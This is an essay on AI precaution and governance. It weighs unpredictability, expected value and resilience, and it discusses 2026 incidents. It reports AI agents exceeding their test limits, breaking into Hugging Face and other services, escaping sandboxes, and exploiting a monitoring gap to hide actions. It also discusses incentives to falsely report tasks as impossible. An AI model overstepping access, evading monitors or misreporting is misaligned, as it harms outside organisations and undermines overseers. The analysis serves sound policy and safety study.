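The fear of a takeover rests partly on the claim that nobody can predict when an AI will be able to take control. This claim is well supported if it means that nobody can give a reliable date. AISI's two estimates of when AI would reach the same ability were more than a year apart, and progress was faster than either. It is even harder to predict how an AI will act in unfamiliar situations, because small changes in the setting can make a large difference and the worst cases may involve many agents acting together.

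The claim is overstated if it means that dangerous abilities appear without warning. Many apparent jumps follow from gradual improvements that people could have measured, and the length of tasks that AI can complete has kept growing for years on every test described here. The failed forecasts also don't show that AI always advances faster than experts expect. Forecasters mostly underestimated AI on tests with clear answers and overestimated it on messy work in real organisations. Keeping a botnet running while people try to remove it is probably more like the messy work.

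Forecasters can also make better predictions by measuring the parts of an ability separately. In Palisade Research's replication tests, the overall success rate rose sharply between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Separate scores for each step could have shown that Opus 4 already broke in reliably and only had to get better at installing the copy.

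## Does unpredictability justify caution?

Unpredictability alone is not a reason for caution. Nobody can predict which songs will be popular next summer, and nobody wants to restrict songwriting. People who argue that AI's unpredictable abilities are a reason to slow down are also assuming something about the harm and about the remedy. In full, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI will be able to seize computers it was not given and keep them.
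2. An AI with that ability might use it before anyone was ready to stop it.
3. The harm could be grave.
4. The harm could be hard to reverse.
5. Slowing down or restricting AI would make the harm less likely or less severe.
6. The cost would be acceptable, and no cheaper measure would work as well.
7. Governments and companies should therefore slow down or restrict AI.

Only the first step concerns unpredictability, and it holds at least for dates. The 2026 break-ins lend some support to the second.

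How hard the harm is to reverse depends on what the AI does and how its developer releases it. Internet providers cleared most of the Mirai botnet in two weeks, but an AI botnet that quickly replaced the machines it lost could last much longer. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. The case for caution is therefore stronger before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it sells access to the same model.

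### When waiting pays

One way to support the argument is to weigh possible gains and losses by their probabilities. Suppose a company has built an agent that may or may not be dangerous. Deploying it gains 10 points if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, counting the effects on everyone and not just the company. If there is a 95 per cent chance that it is safe, deploying it now is worth

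0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

points on average. Never deploying it is worth nothing. On these numbers, expected value counts against a ban, even though the possible loss is ten times the possible gain.

The company could also wait, at a cost of 1 point.

| Choice | Result if the agent is safe | Result if it is dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
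| Wait, learn the truth, and deploy only if the agent is safe | 9 | −1 | 8.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and deploy anyway | 9 | −101 | 3.5 |

Delay helps the company here only if it learns something in the meantime. Otherwise, it takes the same gamble later and is a point worse off.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) applied this kind of reasoning to land. A developer can put off building on a wilderness but cannot restore it after building. If people may still learn how much the wilderness is worth to them, leaving it alone has extra value, which economists call *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD, the argument needs uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. It doesn't assume a special fear of losses.

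Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, precisely distinguishes the extra value of learning from the net benefit of waiting. In the example, learning the truth is worth 5 points, the difference between the two kinds of waiting. Waiting is worth only 4 points more than deploying now, because delay reduces the value by a point.

The case for caution also depends on whether a mistake can be reversed. If the company could withdraw a dangerous agent after losing 10 points instead of 100, deploying now would be worth 9 points, and even a delay that revealed whether the agent was dangerous would lose more points than it saved.

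Real delays rarely show for certain whether an agent is dangerous. Suppose the company spends the delay on a test that catches a share *d* of dangerous agents and never fails a safe one. Waiting is then worth 3.5 + 5*d*, which beats deploying now only if the test catches more than 20 per cent of dangerous agents. If the test also fails one safe agent in ten, it has to catch more than 39 per cent. Those are modest requirements, but Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a company could learn very little from even a long delay.

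A company might learn more by giving the agent to a few customers first. This limits the harm if the harm grows with the number of customers, as it does when a chatbot gives bad advice. It offers much less protection against a program that spreads by itself, as Robert Morris's worm did after a single release.

Keeping options open can also mean acting early. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on the Institute for Law & AI's website, assumes that governments will need years to build the institutions to govern very powerful AI, and so cannot wait until it exists to start. But a policy can also do irreversible harm, for example if officials later refuse to lift a restriction that was meant to be temporary, which closes off options.

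### Planning for the worst case

The result of the example depends heavily on the 5 per cent chance of danger. Deploying now loses points on average once that chance exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Two people who agree about everything else will therefore disagree about deployment if one puts the chance of danger at 5 per cent and the other at 10.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can settle disagreements over the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025, they note that car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, and poker players from a precise model of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This problem affects low estimates as well as high ones, so an estimate of 0.1 per cent is no easier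 to justify than one of 10 per cent.

Some philosophers therefore look for a rule that works without probabilities. One such rule, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Following it in the example means never deploying the agent, because waiting for the truth could lose a point. That gives up a very good chance of 9 points to avoid losing one, which few people would consider sensible.

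The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts maximin only under certain conditions. In the account given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, his core precautionary principle applies when all of the following are true:

- People cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or have only very insecure estimates.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
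- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. People who insure their homes against fire would usually be richer without the policy, but they care much more about not ending up homeless.

It is hard to find an AI danger that clearly meets all four conditions. Losing the whole internet would be unacceptable to almost everyone, but there is little evidence that an AI could take control of it. A slow botnet on badly secured devices is realistic, but people have lived with botnets for years. An agent shutting down a region's hospitals or power supply is a better candidate, because the shutdown would be intolerable and would not require control of the whole internet.

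The condition about gains is also hard to meet, at least for a general halt to AI. A patient who hopes AI will help find a cure cares a great deal about what a halt would give up. Keeping an untested agent off the open internet gives up far less, so Gardiner's principle supports narrow restrictions better than broad ones.

Another rule, *minimax regret*, gives more weight to lost benefits. Under this rule, people choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice they could have made. Never deploying the agent could leave the company 10 points behind the best choice, and deploying now could leave it 100 points behind. Waiting for the truth could leave it at most 1 point behind, so the company would wait under this rule rather than ban the agent, as it would under maximin.

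Critics have also questioned whether any one principle captures what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does.

Unpredictability may be the wrong reason to focus on worst cases. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the view that worse outcomes deserve extra attention, even when their probabilities are known, supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. If so, the seriousness of the harm would matter more than the difficulty of predicting it, and someone who knew that the chance of danger was exactly 5 per cent could have just as much reason for caution as someone who had no idea.

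### Precaution has risks of its own

Precautionary principles differ greatly in what they demand. Most of the well-known versions were written for the environment or public health, so the last column of the table applies them to AI by analogy.

| Version | What it requires | What it could mean for a new AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Governments must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage | A government could not reject affordable safety tests just because nobody had proved the agent dangerous |
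| David Resnik's version (2003) | People should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious | The developer would adjust its safeguards to what the agent could do and reach |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | People should take precautions before anyone has fully established cause and effect, and those proposing an activity bear the burden of proof | The developer would have to show that the agent was safe enough |
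| The "strong" principle that Cass Sunstein attacks | Governments must regulate any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high | Nobody could deploy the agent |

Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including caution. Suppose a government blocks an agent that might break into other people's computers. A hospital's small security team might have used that agent to find a weakness before criminals did. Since allowing the agent and blocking it each create a possible risk, the principle forbids both.

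Defenders of precaution reply that hardly anyone proposes such a principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Officials long disregarded the dangers of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

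Sunstein also thinks weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, contain only what everyone already accepts. The philosopher Daniel Steel answers that even a weak version limits how governments may reach decisions, without determining what they decide. For example, a minister who said "we will act once we have proof" would violate it.

Sunstein's objection shows that caution isn't always the safe choice, but a particular restriction can still be justified if it prevents more harm than it causes. This is unusually hard to judge for hacking, because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain which side will benefit more.

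### Lost benefits

Delaying a useful AI deprives people of its help, even if the delay harms nobody directly. Doctors, scientists and teachers already use AI, and some of the people a delayed system could have helped will die before it is released.

The example gives a rough idea of how much delay is justified. If waiting reveals the truth, it is worthwhile as long as it loses fewer than 5 points, or half the total benefit of a safe agent. If waiting reveals nothing, no loss is justified. Critics who stress the benefits lost to delay therefore have a strong case against open-ended pauses with no plan for learning.

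Adding up gains and losses also hides who gains and who loses. The developer and its customers get most of the benefit of a persistent agent, while the owner of a hijacked server may get none. Some ethicists object to weighing risks without considering whether people accepted them or had them imposed. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's test. On this view, the developer owes outsiders some precaution even when the total benefits of deployment outweigh the harms.

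### Rivals who will not wait

A cautious company may also lose customers to a careless one without making anyone safer. Bengio and colleagues describe this competitive pressure among both companies and countries. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

In the example, suppose there is a probability *r* that a rival deploys an equally dangerous agent while the company waits. If the agents are dangerous, everyone then suffers the loss of 100 points whatever the company has learned. Waiting is worth

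8.5 − 5*r*,

so it still beats deploying now unless the chance of a reckless rival is above 80 per cent. If a rival is certain to go ahead, waiting is worth 3.5, the same as if the company had learned nothing.

This calculation assumes that a second dangerous agent would add no further harm and that the rival would take none of the company's gains. Both assumptions are doubtful. If two agents do more damage than one, waiting helps even when a rival goes ahead. If the rival takes all the customers, the company loses more than a point by waiting. The company could also publish what it learns, which might persuade the rival to stop.

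Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race into unsafe uses of AI, because accidents mainly hurt the country that allows them. They point out that countries had an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power. The comparison is less reassuring for agents on the internet, because their accidents can easily start in one country and cause damage in another.

The objection about rivals is therefore strong against a company pausing alone when its competitors are close behind. It is weaker against a shared restriction if the parties can check whether the others are complying.

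### Could the argument justify any restriction?

Almost all new technologies might have unpredictable effects, so an argument from unpredictability could seem to justify banning them all. Kapoor and Narayanan raise this concern in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed requiring a way for officials to read private messages, because criminals might use encryption to hide from the police. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

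They ask people who favour extraordinary restrictions on AI where they would stop. Would they ban open-weight models, require approval for every new model, or prevent researchers from moving abroad? They argue that someone who can't answer should expect demands for restrictions to grow as AI improves.

Defenders of precaution accept limits. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree at least that a threat must be a realistic possibility. Resnik adds that a reasonable precaution should be effective, proportionate, cost-effective and consistent with how people treat similar threats.

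An official who wants to stop an AI company from testing hacking agents on a poorly isolated network should also be willing to stop a human security team with similarly powerful tools, unless the two cases differ in a relevant way, such as the agents' speed or their tendency to act outside the scope of the test. Unpredictability alone would not justify treating them differently, because people are unpredictable too.

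### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society to withstand harm, which they call *resilience*, than prevent people from getting powerful AI. Resilience includes better protection for hospitals and power grids, early warning systems, reports of AI failures and legal protection for whistleblowers. They consider most of these measures worthwhile whatever happens to AI. Better protection makes a hospital safer from criminals and disgruntled employees as well as AI agents.

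They think restrictions are brittle by comparison. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could affect them all. In the 2000s, worms spread easily because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Restrictions can also fail all at once if someone steals a model or finds a cheap way to train one. In their later Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions can delay the spread of new capabilities by only a few months.

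A few months may still be valuable. Suppose waiting teaches the company nothing about its agent, but defenders use the time to repair enough systems to cut the possible loss from 100 points to 40. Waiting is then worth 6.5 points, compared with 4.5 for deploying at once. Restriction and resilience can therefore support each other, as long as defenders make the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been bad at this, that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

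Their case for resilience applies best to misuse. They object, among other things, that restrictions burden the companies that make tools rather than the criminals who misuse them. That objection is weak when no criminal is involved. OpenAI itself was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a rule about how it tests agents would restrict the party responsible for the harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical that an AI would cause harm without a malicious user. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them from the shop, so its makers switch it off and redesign it. Events in 2026 only partly support this view. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the July attack and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But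 the attack happened during testing, before anyone had trusted that research model with an important decision.

They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. The comparison gives some support for waiting, because delay is useful when people can use the time to learn. But a company that delays a useful agent gives up the benefits of using it in the meantime, while the astronomers gave up nothing as they measured.

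Some forms of resilience could also make an AI takeover easier. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open-weight releases, which spread power and give defenders better tools, but they concede that these releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The self-replication experiments also relied on open-weight models, though none were superintelligent.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide how cautious to be before they know how dangerous AI is, a problem known as the evidence dilemma. According to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, acting too early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

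Evidence is slow to arrive partly because testing has limits. Bengio and colleagues add that developers don't publish some of what they know, such as what they trained a model on and what went wrong during development. Competition also discourages developers from spending time finding out more.

Lawmakers who acted early risked measuring the wrong thing. Some rules decide which models need extra safety measures by how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which a threshold based on training does not count.

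Evidence about AI can go out of date quickly. The report, which came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025, judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape everyone's control and leave no clear way to regain it. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company and stayed active in OpenAI's own systems for days. OpenAI regained control, so the judgement was not wrong, but a government that relied on the report would have had little warning of an attack on that scale.

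The dilemma is less severe for precautions that also produce evidence. If a government requires companies to report break-ins by their agents, it learns how common break-ins are and can drop the requirement if they are rare. A ban on the agents would prevent some break-ins but might also prevent anyone from learning how to make the agents safe. Governments can act before they are certain, even when they can't yet justify a ban. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards.

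### How far does the argument go?

Without evidence of danger, unpredictability justifies precautions that are easy to take and reverse and that help people learn, but not a long or general halt, because the size of the danger, the benefit of the halt and the value of the lost progress would all be guesses.

Evidence can change this quickly. In the example, suppose an incident occurs that is twice as likely if the agent is dangerous as if it is safe. The chance of danger rises from 5 to about 9.5 per cent, and deploying the agent would now lose about half a point on average. The agent is still probably safe, but the incident is enough to reverse the decision.

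The July attack is strong evidence that capable agents with reduced safeguards may break into outside systems when their tasks are very hard or impossible. This justifies firm restrictions on how companies run such agents, even if the restrictions have drawbacks, because the attack has already done harm that better isolation would probably have reduced. The attack is much weaker evidence that an AI could keep control of a large part of the internet while its owners tried to take it back. The case for halting AI development to prevent such a takeover still rests mainly on how bad it would be.

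## Which precautions suit a danger that needs no malice?

Many precautions against computer crime depend on recognising hostile people. AI companies check who their customers are, block suspicious requests and close criminals' accounts. These measures help against the spies and thieves in Anthropic's misuse report. They would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its own agents on a test it had chosen. A filter that blocks all hacking might have helped, but OpenAI had reduced such safeguards to see how well its models could hack.

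Precautions against a danger that needs no malice should work regardless of what the agent and its operator want. They can limit the agent's task, its access or its operator's authority, or make the wider network harder to damage.

### Clear limits and permission to stop

A well-written task specifies which systems the agent may use and what it should do if they are not enough. Someone who wants an agent to compare insurance prices might list five websites and add, "If a site wants a password you don't have, stop and ask me."

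Better wording would probably not have prevented the July attack, since the agents' instructions already limited them to one flaw and they knowingly used others. In Irregular's test, the instructions clearly but wrongly said there was no internet access, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol mistook a real website for part of the simulation. Software that blocked every address outside the test would have protected that website whatever the model believed.

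Requiring agents to stop and ask suits the many cases where the task was impossible. Trajectory Labs told its agents never to give up, and they targeted Epoch AI's website. But an agent that learns from its scores will stop only if stopping scores well. In the worked example about break-ins, an agent that expects its operator to catch 20 per cent of them scores 0.5 points on average by breaking in. If its task is impossible, an honest report is the better choice only if it scores more than that.

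Such a generous reward could also lead an agent to give up on tasks that are hard but possible. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of solving a task honestly could earn more by declaring it impossible. The developer could refuse to reward false reports, but only if it knew which tasks were impossible, and ExploitGym's designers did not know this.

### Fewer permissions and separate tests

An agent that answers customers' questions about late parcels needs to read their orders, but not to change their addresses or issue refunds. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, uses the term "excessive agency" for agents with too much freedom to act. NDTV (2026) describes how such an agent, while doing a legitimate task, can come across a weakness, such as a badly configured database, and combine its tools in a way nobody intended.

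OpenAI had given many agents the same login for its software store. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced *standing privileges*, which are permissions that stay in force even when nobody needs them. Narrower permissions would have made one agent's break-in less useful to the others, but would not have removed the store's undiscovered flaws. Narrower permissions would also have made little difference to the US Department of Education, whose public website anyone can visit.

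Separating tests from live systems would have changed more of the 2026 cases than any other measure, because agents can't break into a company they can't reach. Separation is hard to maintain, though. OpenAI announced stronger isolation on 18 August, but in September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used, and says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

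Several barriers are safer than one only if they fail separately. If each of two barriers fails one time in ten, independently of the other, both fail together one time in a hundred. But the second barrier adds nothing if one stolen login opens both. OpenAI says its new controls should prevent a single break-in from giving access to the internet.

Monitoring can catch agents that get past the barriers. OpenAI now aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Responding within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the July agents, which took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers. It would be too slow for some attacks, such as the one on Perplexity, in which an agent sent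 about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes.

The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use, and it can have gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

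### Limits on the people in charge

An obedient agent is only as careful as the person giving it orders. Amodei worries that automated weapons would carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse, and he wants courts and legislatures to oversee them, as well as commanders. Similar oversight of an ordinary agent would stop the ticket company's owner from using it to take the crisis helpline's computing power.

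A company can also require a second person to approve dangerous decisions, such as switching off safeguards or connecting a test to the internet. The approver should come from outside the team, because colleagues with the same deadline are likely to make the same mistake. OpenAI's staff let ExploitGym continue after the alert of 27 June. An outside approver might have stopped it then, two weeks before the attack, but only if they had understood the alert.

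Requiring a second signature would not stop the operator who attacked Perplexity, because a criminal would not seek approval. An agent that refused to steal logins for anyone would be a better defence, but users of open-weight models can often remove such refusals.

### A network that can take a blow

Other organisations can protect themselves without knowing what AI companies are doing. OpenAI lists the weaknesses that attackers already exploit, including systems that manufacturers no longer support, irregular patching and flaws in widely used open-source software.

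In July, agents took over an OpenAI machine through a publicly known flaw. Patching would have closed that route, but could not have closed the routes that depended on undiscovered flaws or working logins.

Even a finished repair may not reach the people who need it. OpenAI's tests revealed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the underlying error since February, but nobody knew that the error was a security risk, and no new version came out until OpenAI reported the flaw.

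Replacing insecure televisions and routers would make a slow AI botnet less likely, though it would not have prevented any of the 2026 break-ins, which were into organisations' servers and websites. Owners have little reason to pay for replacements, because a hijacked television still works. The authorities can take down a botnet without the owners' help. The FBI and Google took down one made up of two million smart TVs, according to a headline in TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026). But another botnet can hijack the same sets unless someone repairs or replaces them.

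Fallback systems, such as paper records in a hospital or manual controls in a power station, limit the damage when everything else fails. They have to be independent of the main system, since a backup running the same faulty software may crash too. They would have helped little in the known break-ins, where agents mostly copied data, because fallbacks can't undo copying. They would be far more useful against the regional shutdown that Gary Marcus fears, and they work equally well against outages unrelated to AI.

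### What the developers did

The July attack also hit four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). After the attack, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer while it looked for evidence of good behaviour in smaller runs.

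This resembles a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Asking for evidence before a large training run makes sense when the danger can arise during the run, but its value depends on who judges the evidence, and in this case OpenAI judged its own.

The second pause followed the September escape and covered OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, with internet access barred during training.

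OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported in September. This makes it harder for criminals to use Astra but does nothing about an agent that misbehaves inside OpenAI. Elon Musk thinks that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His suggestion has the same weakness, because the research model that did most of the damage in July was never going to be public.

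Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported. In August it said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that by the end of November the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The article adds that Anthropic, like its competitors, kept announcing more powerful models after calling for a slowdown in September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has now paused new frontier releases until it gets better at spotting misuse.

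### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains why he now favours slowing down. In 2023, he argues, a pause would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He calls this "pacing the frontier" and links the phrase to an open letter of that name from AI employees. His plan has three steps:

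1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step is the easiest to start. Banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Six METR researchers have worked with such access at Anthropic since mid-October. An evaluator working at OpenAI in June could have questioned the decision to let ExploitGym continue. But the blogger Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access falls short of an employee's, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

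The second step may need government help, because Amodei expects legal obstacles to some kinds of coordination. Competition law, for instance, generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research.

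The speed limit would not have affected the July attack, because the agents were hacking, not designing new models. The risk assessments are more relevant. Amodei's November proposal requires one before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). His June proposal would have let the government block a model's deployment, but that power might not have covered a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

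### Promises and laws

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the board. One of its aims is to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways," according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. This aim concerns a model's actions regardless of motive, so it covers an agent without malice.

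The accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves some questions unanswered.

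| Measure | Legal force | What it requires | What it could have added before the July attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | A check on whether OpenAI's monitoring covered its research models |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Binding once in effect | Developers disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents | Some outside scrutiny of OpenAI's procedures, but no barrier around the test |
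| Amodei's November proposal | None unless Congress passes it | Risk assessments, tests, embedded evaluators and limits on speed | An assessment of the research model before OpenAI used it |
| Bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | None unless Congress passes it | A permanent ban on superintelligent AI | Probably nothing, because the July models were not superintelligent |

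Incident reports can warn other possible victims after a break-in. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing their records after the July attack. A legal duty to report would make such warnings depend less on a company's goodwill. But it would not have led to an earlier report in July, because OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible.

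Companies can also comply with only the letter of a law. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and kept a separate policy of its own. He doubts that risk reports or audits will achieve much unless someone can act on a bad result.

At the start of December, the United States still had no federal law of the kind Amodei wants. Punto Informatico thinks such a law is more likely in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump can veto a bill. His administration's "Super Intelligence Force," announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

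### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown worry most about rivals. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's first proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins." The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The third step of Amodei's plan can't succeed without both the U.S. and Chinese governments.

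Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If a company has a three-month lead, a six-week delay uses up half of it. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", and wants to keep advanced chips from China so that democratic countries can slow down without losing their lead.

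Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules written for companies with large legal departments to keep out smaller competitors. His concern about officials is a serious objection to giving one agency the power to block models, and Amodei's June proposal tried to address it by limiting that power to four specific risks. The concern applies much less to incident reports, which inform officials without giving them power over a model's release.

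Other critics think pacing is too weak. Casar wants to ban any AI too powerful for humans to control. Zvi objects that Amodei promises to stop if he decides AI can't be built safely but doesn't explain how he would find out.

The measures best supported by the 2026 break-ins, such as isolated tests, narrow permissions and faster alerts, don't require anyone to agree on how fast AI should advance. They take time, and OpenAI says its security work has delayed its research at great cost. But this work also helps protect the company itself, since the July agents broke into OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. A developer therefore has some reason to take these measures even if its rivals don't.
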